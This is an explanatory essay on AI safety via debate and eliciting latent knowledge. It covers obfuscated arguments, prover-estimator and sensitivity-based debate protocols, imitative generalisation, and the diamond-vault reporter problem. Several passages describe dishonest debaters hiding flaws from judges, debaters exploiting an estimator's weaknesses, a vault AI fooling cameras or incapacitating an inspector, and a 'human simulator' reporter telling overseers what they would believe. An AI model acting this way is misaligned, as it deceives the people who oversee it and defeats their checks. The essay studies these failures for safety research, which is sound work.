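Even honest debaters have to give arguments that differ from the way they reached their conclusions, so the judge cannot reject an argument for that reason alone. Honest debaters may have used intuitions and shortcuts, which they must either justify to the judge or do without in the debate. In the three icebergs case, Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the debate ended on one particular claim. To avoid this, the honest debater would have had to rebuild part of the argument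 around all the forces on the ice, including the buoyancy of the air.

According to Barnes and Christiano, the problem arises when the following conditions hold:

- The model has learned concepts, rules of thumb or instincts that let it answer the question quickly.
- Someone can construct a false argument so unlike those concepts that they don't help the model find the flaw.
- Either every argument a person could follow is so long and unwieldy that the model couldn't find a mistake in it, or there is one the model could check properly, but the model can't convince the judge of this.

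In the last case, Bob has a good argument and knows that any mistake in it would have been obvious to both debaters. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to point one out as strong evidence that the argument is sound. But Bob may know this only from having seen many similar problems. Even an argument in terms the judge understands then depends on an intuition that Bob can't pass on.

A reader of the post proposed that Bob start a new debate about whether Alice's argument is the kind whose flaws are hard to find. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the same difficulty. An experienced physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to justify that feeling. She suggested that debate probably isn't suited to this sort of knowledge, and that imitative generalisation might handle it instead.

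### How large an argument the judge can trust

The result that debate reaches PSPACE depends on an opponent who can find the false branch of an exponentially large tree. If the debaters have only polynomial time, and a dishonest one can make an argument whose flaw neither can find, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, writes a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. The proof can be longer than a person would want to read, but Merlin must be able to write out all of it.

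For debate, this means the whole argument, in the judge's terms, has to be short enough for the debaters to go through themselves. Another reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full cases in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice, but that it doesn't get beyond MA. With enough computing power to check every step, people could even skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read both cases.

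The limit weakens Shah's answer to the time traveller case. A tree of $2^{1000}$ claims may exist in principle, but nobody can write it out. The judge can trust a single path through it only if there is good reason to think the opponent would have known which claim to attack.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* works within this limit by having Alice write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the obvious shortcut fails. Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to spell out for a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. The shortcut is for Alice to list her own 1,000 steps, let Bob dispute one, and spell out only that one, for a total of 2,000.

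This would work if Bob always knew which step was wrong. But Alice can fill her list with questions that even the AI's learned shortcuts can't answer, guess the answers, and get exactly one wrong. Bob can't tell which one, so he has to ask her to spell out all 1,000, which brings the debate back to a million steps.

The essay discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions like the ones in her argument. Bob would write the questions, so he could choose ones whose answers he already knows. If her argument depended on factoring, for example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to recover them. If she failed, the judge would have reason to doubt her claims about RSA-2048. This approach works in some of the cases the essay describes but not in others.

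Barnes explained that obfuscation affects iterated amplification as well as debate. In iterated amplification, a model answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones. The division may include questions the model can't answer, and people can't always tell a bad division from a good one without expanding the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Making the dishonest debater find the error

Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of checking a whole argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls avoiding them an area of active research. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules under which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

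Alice is now the prover, and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates how likely "yes" is to be correct.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how these probabilities depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the last three steps with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle.

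The score depends on whether Bob's estimates are consistent. If his estimates for the subclaims imply a different estimate for the claim they support than the one he gave earlier, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses points if she didn't. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces new estimates from Bob. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest Alice can make up for early losses when Bob's estimates are finally compared with the truth.

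Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He can then give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while still holding that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim that the judge can settle and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

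The 2020 rules also let debaters give probabilities that depended on one another, but Bob had to find an error in Alice's argument. Now Alice has to find an error in Bob's doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs only somewhat more computing power and produces estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth. This fixes the original problem, which was the honest side's workload.

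The proof has some important limits. Its bound on Bob's work grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. Bob also has to know what Alice knows. Irving said in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

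### What honest arguments must look like

The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose her claim is true but depends on a thousand steps all being right. Bob can say that the claim is false because exactly one step is wrong, without saying which, and so give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, she can show only that Bob's estimate was off by 0.1 percentage points. Bob's reply would have been fair if she had been hiding a mistake, and the scoring gives no way to distinguish the two cases.

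Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the main answer then has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are related. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the main answer is wrong, so $\rho$ is 10. If it needs only two out of three, the same chance of error in each can add up to at most 15%, so $\rho$ is 1.5. The paper's original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which three of its current authors found and fixed.

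If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even if she is right, because the rules err on the side of safety. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claim, and they draw on an old method of correcting errors by majority vote. The judge then needs some reason to think that the evidence is independent. For example, three newspaper reports provide little more evidence than one if they all copied the same press release. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

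In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with this protocol. Both debaters started as copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Larger models ruled on the final claims. The debaters settled into uninformative exchanges or strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

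Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the training method can learn, not just the size of the models. They may be right, but their experiment can't settle it. They tested very small debaters and trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about the subclaims instead of on its score in the game. They also assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments that experts can't work out.

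### Measuring how much one mistake matters

The later protocol of Li and colleagues removes some of these limits. In it, Bob either objects that an argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random. He has to understand how the subclaims combine to support the main claim, but he doesn't need to know whether any of them is true.

Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of mistakes that would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, $\rho$, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main claim is false, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

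If Alice says three sources support her, and two would be enough, each source gets a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5, and Bob has at least a two-in-three chance of picking a false one. If she makes two claims and needs both, each gets a weight of 1, and his chance may be only one in two.

Over ten levels, the difference becomes very large. In a tree built from two-out-of-three splits, which has 59,049 claims at the bottom, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate in 58. If every split needs both of its claims, as in the argument about the coins, the tree has only 1,024 claims at the bottom, but Bob may catch a lie just once in 1,024 debates. The new protocol doesn't solve that example, because it would take about 4,700 debates to have a 99% chance of catching Alice, and checking every claim would be quicker.

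The protocol's guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question instead of on average, and because each debater can win by being honest without adapting to the opponent's strategy. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because their black-box limit on efficiency applies to each argument separately. If the least sensitive version of an argument still has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, the number of judgements has to grow with $\rho^d$, even if the checker can see the entire tree and has an honest Bob to help.

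Verification without an opponent faces a similar barrier. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can work for all computations involving a black box. If the answer depends on many unpredictable judgements all being correct, the checker has to check every one. Fragile arguments therefore seem hard to verify in general.

### True answers without a usable argument

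Barnes admired the proof behind prover-estimator debate, but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the method didn't solve the examples from 2020. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by trusting neither. Irving agreed with her assessment.

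The new protocols reduce one danger the objection raises, that debate might train a network to give false answers. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's expected score falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers with stable arguments, so developers could see that the training had failed. This improves safety, at least in theory, but an honest debater who can't make such an argument still isn't rewarded.

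Both protocols also assume that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim in her tree, and that human judgement can settle the claims at the bottom. Neither protocol helps her build the tree. If her knowledge can't be broken down into claims a person could judge, the theorems don't apply.

Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know which part of an argument to attack. A mathematician, for example, may be able to tell quickly whether a lemma in a proof about prime numbers is right. The judge could then trust long and fragile arguments, provided they matched the debaters' own concepts. But she adds that even such a protocol wouldn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a model may know things for which there is no argument that people could understand.

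Another hope is that debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to give but may be fairly rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics. She mentions a counterexample from Christiano in which a model learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated sentence. The model might be right that a word means "regret" and not "sorrow", but its evidence would be spread over millions of sentences in both languages, and showing the judge a few of them would not establish which translation is correct.

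## Knowledge learned from examples rather than by reasoning

Barnes expected debate to work poorly for knowledge that a model gains by generalising from examples, as people learn to recognise faces, rather than by reasoning step by step. Barnes and Christiano still thought it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps a very long one, whose steps a person could follow. But obfuscated arguments limit the length of argument that a judge can trust. They concluded that people would sometimes need a reason to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking each case by debate.

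### A claim with nothing underneath it

Suppose a network was trained on ten million photographs of moles, each labeled with its biopsy result. Alice and Bob, two copies of the network, debate whether a new mole is cancerous. Alice says it is, because moles like this one usually are. That is her real reason, since training strengthened whatever made the network's predictions correct. Bob replies that moles like this one are usually harmless. Neither claim can be broken into subclaims, so the judge has no way to choose between two assertions of the same form.

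Alice could point to features the judge can see, such as a mole's uneven border, but Bob can point to harmless moles with uneven borders. If the features the judge can see were all the evidence, a printed checklist would be as accurate as the network.

On AXRP, Barnes described how debate could handle such a claim in principle. Alice says how well her rule of thumb worked on each half of the training data, and Bob challenges whichever figure is wrong. They then split the disputed half in the same way. With ten million photographs, 24 splits narrow the dispute to a single photograph, and the judge only has to compare the network's prediction with the biopsy.

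To play this way, the debaters would need to remember how the rule did on each photograph. But a network doesn't store those results. Training adjusts its internal numbers after each batch of examples, and only the adjusted numbers remain. Barnes thought it completely unreasonable to expect debaters to play this game well. Bob might be sure that Alice's total is too high but have no idea which half to challenge, the same problem he had with obfuscated arguments.

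Developers could store the photographs and let the debaters consult them. Somebody would then have to go through the data whenever a debater appealed to experience, and Barnes pointed out that nobody can keep doing that. Alice's claim was also about moles like this one, and the count might only show how often the network is right about moles in general. The network's own measure of similarity determines which of the ten million are like this one, and the judge doesn't share that measure.

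Barnes saw some reason to hope that AI debaters would explain their intuitions better than people do. People may lose track of their reasoning because they have little use for it once they have an answer, while a model that wins debates by explaining itself might learn to keep its reasons. The benefit probably depends on when debate training starts. Barnes said that a model could learn everything it knows about the world from people's verdicts on its claims, though this would be inefficient. Developers could instead start with a language model that has already learned much from text. That model would have formed most of its habits of prediction before anyone rewarded it for explaining them, so debate training may come too late to recover its reasons.

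### What a good record can establish

The judge may not need reasons to trust a network that has a good record, just as the husband trusted his wife to recognise her brother's voice because she had been right before. If the network is right about 299 randomly chosen moles in a row, the judge can be fairly confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, because a network with a higher error rate would get all 299 right less than once in 20 attempts.

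This record is hard to use in a debate between two copies of the same network, because Alice and Bob share the same past and so it favours neither of them. The judge could instead favour the answer the network gives before anyone assigns it a side. But if the judge always rewarded that answer, the network would win with anything it said first, and the debate would no longer check the answer.

When debaters give probabilities, scoring them works better than declaring a winner. Barnes and Christiano noticed that rewarding debaters for winning would make them overconfident. Suppose each claim in a set has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who picks whichever debater gave the actual outcome a higher probability will pick the dishonest one 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater on how much probability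 it gave to the outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one in each of those 98 cases, or about 2 points in total. It loses 5.3 points in each of the other two, so the honest debater finishes more than 8 points ahead.

Under this rule, a debater does best by reporting its intuition as an honest probability, which it doesn't have to defend. But the rule requires somebody to find out what was true. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. No such result is available when people ask whether a new computer chip design contains a hidden weakness that nobody knows how to test for, or whether a plan will leave them worse off in 40 years.

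Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, notes that people can train a model on some questions they can't yet answer by running experiments to find the answers. But she thinks it unlikely that the questions people can answer, even with experiments, would cover everything a model might learn from its data. For the remaining questions, the judge has to assume that a model that was accurate on the questions people could check is accurate on these too.

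A model trained only on questions people can answer might have learned to give true answers, or to give the answers people would reach. These are the same on every question people get right, so the model's record on those questions can't show which it learned. They differ only on questions that people would get wrong and the model could get right, which is where its knowledge would be most useful.

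### Searching for a guide that people can use

Imitative generalisation is a proposal for applying what a model learns from data to questions with no known answers, while people supervise how it generalises. Christiano devised the original mechanism, and Barnes explains a simplified version. The idea is to search for the written guide that best helps people predict cases with known answers, then have people use that guide on new cases.

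Barnes's example uses a set of dog photographs, $D$, labeled by breed, and a second set, $D'$, without labels. The people doing the work know dogs but can't identify every breed. By chance, every husky in $D$ is standing on snow, while some of the huskies in $D'$ are on grass. A network that learns directly from $D$ might learn to label as a husky whatever appears above a lot of white pixels. This rule works perfectly on $D$ but fails on the huskies in $D'$ that are on grass.

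Imitative generalisation would proceed as follows.

1. The search proposes a guide, $z$. It might say that huskies are big, fluffy dogs resembling wolves, and describe the other breeds in the same way.
2. People judge how plausible the guide is in itself. A model learns to imitate these judgements, which gives $\text{prior}(z)$.
3. People look at a photograph $x$, assume that the guide is correct, and judge how likely each label $y$ is. A model learns to imitate these judgements too, which gives $P(y \mid x, z)$.
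4. The search looks for the guide with the highest total score:

$$\log \text{prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, z).$$

5. People use the winning guide, $z^*$, to label a sample of photographs from $D'$. Another model learns to imitate their labels and does the rest.

People find it hard to assign a probability to a whole guide, so in practice they would compare two guides and say which is more plausible. The models also keep training during the search, because people have to judge new guides as the search reaches them. No model has to work on material unlike its training data. In particular, the model that labels $D'$ has learned from people labelling $D'$, including the examples with grass.

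Suppose the search compares the wolf guide with one that tells people to look for white pixels. Both fit the photographs in $D$ equally well, so the sum in the formula is the same for each. If people find the wolf guide 1,000 times more plausible, its score is higher by the logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, and the search selects it. A person using it who sees a husky on grass will probably label it correctly.

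The data can also outweigh people's expectations. Suppose one guide includes an odd rule about the markings above a husky's eyes, and people find that guide 1,000 times less plausible than a rival. If they give the correct label a 90% probability with the odd guide and 60% with the rival, each photograph adds about 0.4 more to the odd guide's sum than to the rival's. After 18 photographs the odd guide is ahead, even though nobody has explained why its rule works. By Bayes's rule, the guide with the highest sum is the one that people with these judgements should consider most probable after seeing every photograph, even if there are too many for anyone to look at.

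Alice's claim about moles could then become a line in the guide $z$, because people who relied on it would predict the biopsy results better. Bob's opposite claim would make their predictions worse, so the search would reject it. When Alice and Bob next debated a mole, the judge could check which side the guide supports.

### When the guide is too long to read

A guide that contained everything a network had learned about moles might fill a library. The judge could not read it all, just as they could not look through all ten million photographs. Barnes hopes debate, or something like it, could help people use a guide of this size.

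Alice and Bob would assume the guide is correct and debate what to predict about the mole. Alice might quote a passage saying that moles with this pattern of grey dots are usually cancerous. Bob might quote an exception, 4,000 pages later, for moles that have not changed in ten years. The judge would then only need to find out whether this mole has changed. Neither debater would have to recall how the network did on its training data, because the search had already scored the guide against all of that data. Without the guide, every debate about experience would have to go back to the data.

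But debate would bring its own problems. If a prediction depended on thousands of passages that modified one another, a dishonest debater might build an obfuscated argument out of the guide. People would also need help judging whether the guide was plausible, since they could read only small parts of it. An opponent could point out contradictions between passages, but only those it had noticed.

Finding a good guide is also hard. Developers train a network by making tiny changes to its numbers in the direction that improves the result, but they can't change a sentence in such small steps. Barnes suggests having people write different hypotheses about what each breed looks like, and training a model to imitate how they come up with them.

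Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that language may not convey some types of knowledge with reasonable efficiency. It is much easier to teach someone to recognise a husky with photographs than with a description. People who check for features one at a time may also do worse than people, or networks, that recognise the dog at a glance. Pictures might help with dogs because people are very good at seeing, but she finds it much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold.

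Her example of a blind person labelling photographs shows how bad this could get. A written guide would be extremely long, because it would have to explain how to calculate, pixel by pixel, where the edges are and then how to put the edges together into an ear. The person would do much better with a device that reported whether a photograph contained floppy ears or a fluffy coat, even if they didn't know how it worked.

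Barnes therefore suggests that $z$ could be a neural network with notes attached. For example, neuron 327 might have a note that it responds to dogs' ears. The person would run the network on a photograph, read the notes beside the active parts, and decide on a label. The search would adjust the network and the notes together.

It is difficult to make sure that the notes are true. A note that called the snow detector a husky detector would help people predict the labels in $D$ just as well as an accurate one. Barnes relies on the plausibility judgement to solve this. A person who examined the network would see that ears, tail and coat contributed nothing to the "husky detector", and would mark the guide down as implausible. This check is sensible, but it needs a person who already knows that ears and coats help identify a husky. If a note described a property of proteins that no biologist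 had thought of, people might have little idea what ought to contribute to it.

OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several vision networks respond to. Barnes reported that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by exploring the images. This is encouraging, but she doubted that anyone could yet say whether such tools let people use everything a network has learned.

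Knowledge that doesn't fit in the guide remains a problem. A comment on *notes on learning the prior* discusses restricting a model to acting only on a knowledge base people can interpret, which would require something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge. This might make the model safer, but the model couldn't use any knowledge that the base leaves out. Barnes called imitative generalisation a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues later described a counterexample to it.

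### Debaters who have to learn from verdicts

Imitative generalisation does its learning before a debate begins, whereas in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* the learning happens in the debates themselves. The paper argues that much of what an AI knows and people don't is learned from examples. It disputes the common assumption among researchers that an AI's advantage comes from solving problems that are computationally too hard for people. If the extended Church–Turing thesis is right, even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of such problems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a very hard problem, but the paper suggests that it has probably learned something about the cases that arise in nature.

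The paper models training as a series of rounds. In each round, a debater called the Proposer predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question $x$, then exchanges $n$ pairs of arguments with a Responder, and the judge $v$ gives a verdict. The debaters never learn the true answer, and they don't know exactly how the judge decides, only that $v$ belongs to some set of possible judges $\mathcal{V}$. Success is measured by how many of the Proposer's predictions are wrong.

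The judge has to meet one condition. For each question there must be exactly one answer $y$ that the Proposer can get the judge to give, whatever the Responder argues:

$$\exists p^1 \forall r^1 \cdots \exists p^n \forall r^n,\; v(x, p^1, r^1, \ldots, p^n, r^n) = y.$$

Here each $p$ is an argument from the Proposer and each $r$ is a reply. The paper takes this $y$ to be the true answer.

Learning from verdicts is harder than learning from answers, because a debater can win while being wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the same question comes up in every round, and the Proposer chooses between two arguments. One always makes the judge give the true answer. If the Proposer uses the other, the judge adopts whatever answer the Responder gives.

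A Proposer that starts at random has a one-in-four chance of picking both the wrong answer and the useless argument. If the Responder agrees with it, the judge does too. The Proposer then wins, so it has no reason to change and stays wrong permanently. A Responder that always disagrees would prevent this, and the Proposer would find the right combination after 1.5 failed attempts on average. But the payoffs used in earlier debate theory don't rule out a Responder that agrees. In the worst case, a Responder loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies are equally good by that standard. The paper proposes judging the Responder by regret instead, which counts only the rounds it could have won.

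The main theorem is about debaters that cooperate. It uses a quantity called the debate learning dimension. Imagine a tree in which each branch is something the debaters could do in a round, and each branch leads to a verdict and the next question. Every path through the tree has to fit at least one judge in $\mathcal{V}$. For a path $q$, let $m(h,q)$ be the number of wrong predictions along it if $h$ is the true set of answers, and let $\mathcal{H}_q$ contain every $h$ that the verdicts so far have not ruled out. The dimension is then

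$$\mathrm{DLdim}(\mathcal{V}, n) = \sup_{\mathcal{T}} \min_{q \in \mathcal{T}} \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_q} m(h,q),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ ranges over all such trees. Put less formally, the debaters choose the path that limits the damage, while the questions, the verdicts and the truth are as unhelpful as they can be.

By the theorem, debaters that make no random choices can limit their mistakes to a fixed number if and only if this dimension is finite, and the smallest limit they can guarantee is the dimension itself. For example, suppose the debaters know the answer to every question except one, and the judge always gives the true answer to that one. They might get it wrong the first time, but they then learn the answer from the verdict, so the dimension is 1.

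The paper uses the same example to show that opposition can hinder learning. On questions with known answers, the judge is certain to accept a correct answer only if the Proposer picks the right one of two arguments, and which one is right follows no pattern. Opposing debaters can then be wrong in half of all rounds, even if each minimises its worst-case regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This is a constructed case, and it ignores the possibility that cooperating debaters could mislead the judge together, because in the model they share the aim of finding the truth.

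In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each prediction, $k$ wrong answers add little more than $k$ mistakes in the long run. In learning by debate, $k$ wrong verdicts from the judge can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $k$ times the dimension. When the dimension is high, a judge who misunderstands only a few arguments could therefore cause many mistakes.

The theory does not resolve the original difficulty. It covers debaters who learn the truth from a judge, but Alice already knows the truth about the mole and can't convince a judge of it. Her situation cannot arise in the paper's model, because the true answer is by definition one that the Proposer can defend against every reply.

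### When only one debater has the intuition

Alice and Bob were copies of one network, so they had the same intuitions about moles. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) asks what changes when the debaters have learned from different data. Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model criticises its own answers according to written principles.

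In Young's model, every possible answer is a point in a space with many dimensions. What a model has learned determines which directions it can use, and the principles favour one particular direction. The best score a model can reach alone, $K$, is the length of that favoured direction's shadow on the directions the model can use. Debate makes the directions of both models available. If $K$ belongs to the better model, and $\eta$ is the length of the shadow on the new directions that the other one adds, Pythagoras's theorem gives a combined score of $\sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2}$. The advantage of debate is therefore

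$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K.$$

With $K = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the advantage is about 0.008, which would hardly justify using a second model. Raising $\eta$ to 0.6 increases the advantage to about 0.25. While $\eta$ is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the advantage. Once $\eta$ is much larger than $K$, the advantage grows about as fast as $\eta$ does.

If the debaters are copies, $\eta$ is zero and so is the advantage. Young points out that this is the case in self-play, which Irving and colleagues recommended. But Young's model assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, so the judge misses no flaws that an opponent could point out. The result therefore shows that a copy brings no new knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a copy can be a useful critic.

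Oddly, the formula can show no advantage for debate when only one debater has the intuition. Suppose Alice knows everything Bob does and can also recognise a rare cancer that he can't. Bob adds no new directions, so $\eta$ is zero. Alice's knowledge is already part of $K$, because the judge gives her full credit for it as soon as she answers.

Young describes a case called one-sided revelation, although each model in it has knowledge the other lacks. One can use the directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, the other can use $e_1$ and $e_3$, and the best direction under the principles is halfway between $e_2$ and $e_3$. Each model scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1. Young argues that competition makes both models reveal their knowledge, because a model that withholds its knowledge loses to an opponent that doesn't. Young therefore proposes that a second model with different training data could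 draw out the first one's latent knowledge.

Too much competition can keep two models from combining what they know. Suppose an answer that combines their knowledge would score 1, and the best they can do without cooperating is 0.7. If each model gets a bonus of more than 0.3 for pressing its own case, both will do so, and the combined answer never appears.

Young acknowledges that human judges are imperfect, and that a noisy judge might fail to recognise the better answer when only one debater knows it. The objection to debate goes further, claiming that a human judge can't read every direction that either debater represents, whereas Young's judge can. When Alice says that the mole is cancerous, the listener hears the same words whether her claim comes from ten million photographs or from a guess. If the judge could score only some of the directions, knowledge that lay entirely in the others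 would not raise a debater's score, however much of it the debater had.

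## When the AI's concepts do not match the judge's

The judge in the mole debate can't follow Alice's reasons, but the two agree about what a mole is and what a biopsy shows. An AI and a judge may share fewer concepts than that. A network might predict what a hospital camera will show next week without representing anything that corresponds to "patient" or "cancer". To answer a question about a patient, it would have to translate from its own concepts into the judge's, and training would have to teach it the right translation.

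Christiano and colleagues use their imaginary vault to study this problem. They consider several training methods and find a way each could fail, even when carried out as well as possible.

### The vault and the reporter

The vault holds a diamond and has many sensors, locks and other devices. Nobody knows how to operate them all to keep out a skilled burglar, so an AI runs the vault.

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far, together with a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow.
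2. People watch predicted videos and rate them. A model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search goes through many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

People can rate a video without understanding the actions that led to it, but they will rate a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping the burglar, the search will probably find a way to fool the camera.

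More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on a contest between people adding sensors and an AI finding ways around them. Sending someone to look inside the vault only adds another sensor. In the worst case, the AI could incapacitate that person and write their report itself.

The predictor must contain some information about the trick, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Developers could therefore add a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" If the answer were "no", people could reject the plan without knowing how the burglar got in.

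To train the reporter, developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow what is happening and spot any tampering. People answer questions about these easy cases, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope it will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. They suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of quantities and the probabilities that connect them. The predictor's net might have a quantity for what is at every point in space, while the people's might have a single quantity for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the burglar's bag" and "abroad".

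The direct translator searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the human locations it is in. The human simulator looks only at the actions and the video that the predictor expects, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

The human simulator and the direct translator both match every training answer that people get right, so any score based on those answers is the same for both. If people get one of 10,000 questions wrong, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores 10,000, while the direct translator scores 9,999. Training would therefore favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem exists even when every training answer is correct.

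When a plan fools the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If developers rely on the human simulator to choose plans, they will again reward plans that fool people.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They count only clear failures, in which the model understands the question but gives an answer that its own information shows is wrong. Such a counterexample shows that a method could fail, but gives no evidence of how often it would. They don't expect a real network to be a tidy Bayes net, but they think it would be strange for a method to fail on a tidy net and work on a messy one.

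### Labels from the person who planned the theft

The human simulator does so well because people judge the training cases by what they see. One remedy is to take the answers from someone who knows more than the video shows. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another who is watching, and the operator then supplies the correct answers.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that any of those were used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulated the observer would repeat this mistake, while the direct translator would report the tampering.

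But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. The operator used an idea that a person could have, so this observer can find it. Checking every possibility might take too much computation, but the reporter only has to match the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicted a normal-looking video, it must have detected weakness number 9, and the reporter could detect it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator would also get the question wrong. In both cases, the direct translator again has no advantage on the training data.

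Later, the vault's AI might discover that certain harmless-looking conditions corrupt the camera's memory because of a fact about transistors that no person knows. The simulated observer can check every human idea without finding this one, so the reporter's output is that the diamond is safe.

### Using debate to improve the judge

People could learn about the transistors by "doing science", which is what Christiano and colleagues call improving one's picture of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments. AI assistants could speed this up enormously. Debate and iterated amplification are ways to train such assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the training succeeds. Under that assumption, the assistants describe their results as honestly and as well as they can with the time and computing power available, so a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument is no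 longer a concern.

With this help, an operator could learn how the memory fails, use the effect to fool the camera, and give the correct answer. A reporter that simulated a person without this knowledge would answer incorrectly, so training would no longer favour it.

The counterexample to this method concerns the amount of work needed to acquire knowledge. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which trains a network by making tiny changes to its numbers, and nobody has to understand those changes. The assistants have to discover the same facts and also express them in a form that people can follow. There is no particular reason this should take the same amount of work, and for some kinds of knowledge it may take far more.

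Christiano and colleagues compare training a more powerful version of AlphaFold with training a model that can break down and explain why a given protein folds as it does. They think the second model could well be much more expensive to train. Someday the best way to predict what living things do might be to train large networks, and people might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

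They want a method that adds only a little computation to training the vault's AI, so that developers have no economic reason to take the risky option of training without it. Suppose that training the AI costs $100 million, that developers can spend another $10 million on explanations, and that explaining everything the AI has learned would cost $1 billion. If every part costs the same to explain, people will learn about 1% of it. A human simulator can then get every training question right by simulating a person who knows that 1%, because nobody who labeled the data knew more. The vault's AI could still exploit something in the other 99%.

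People could learn about the transistors with $1 billion, and this argument does not depend on their being unable to understand them. Shah's point that a person might grasp an AI's concept after a billion years of study therefore does not rebut it.

A debate saves the judge time by following only one path through an explanation. But each debater must still be able to produce whichever part of the explanation its opponent disputes, and a network trained only to predict has never had to do that. If training it to do so takes a lot of compute, a short transcript doesn't reduce the compute needed.

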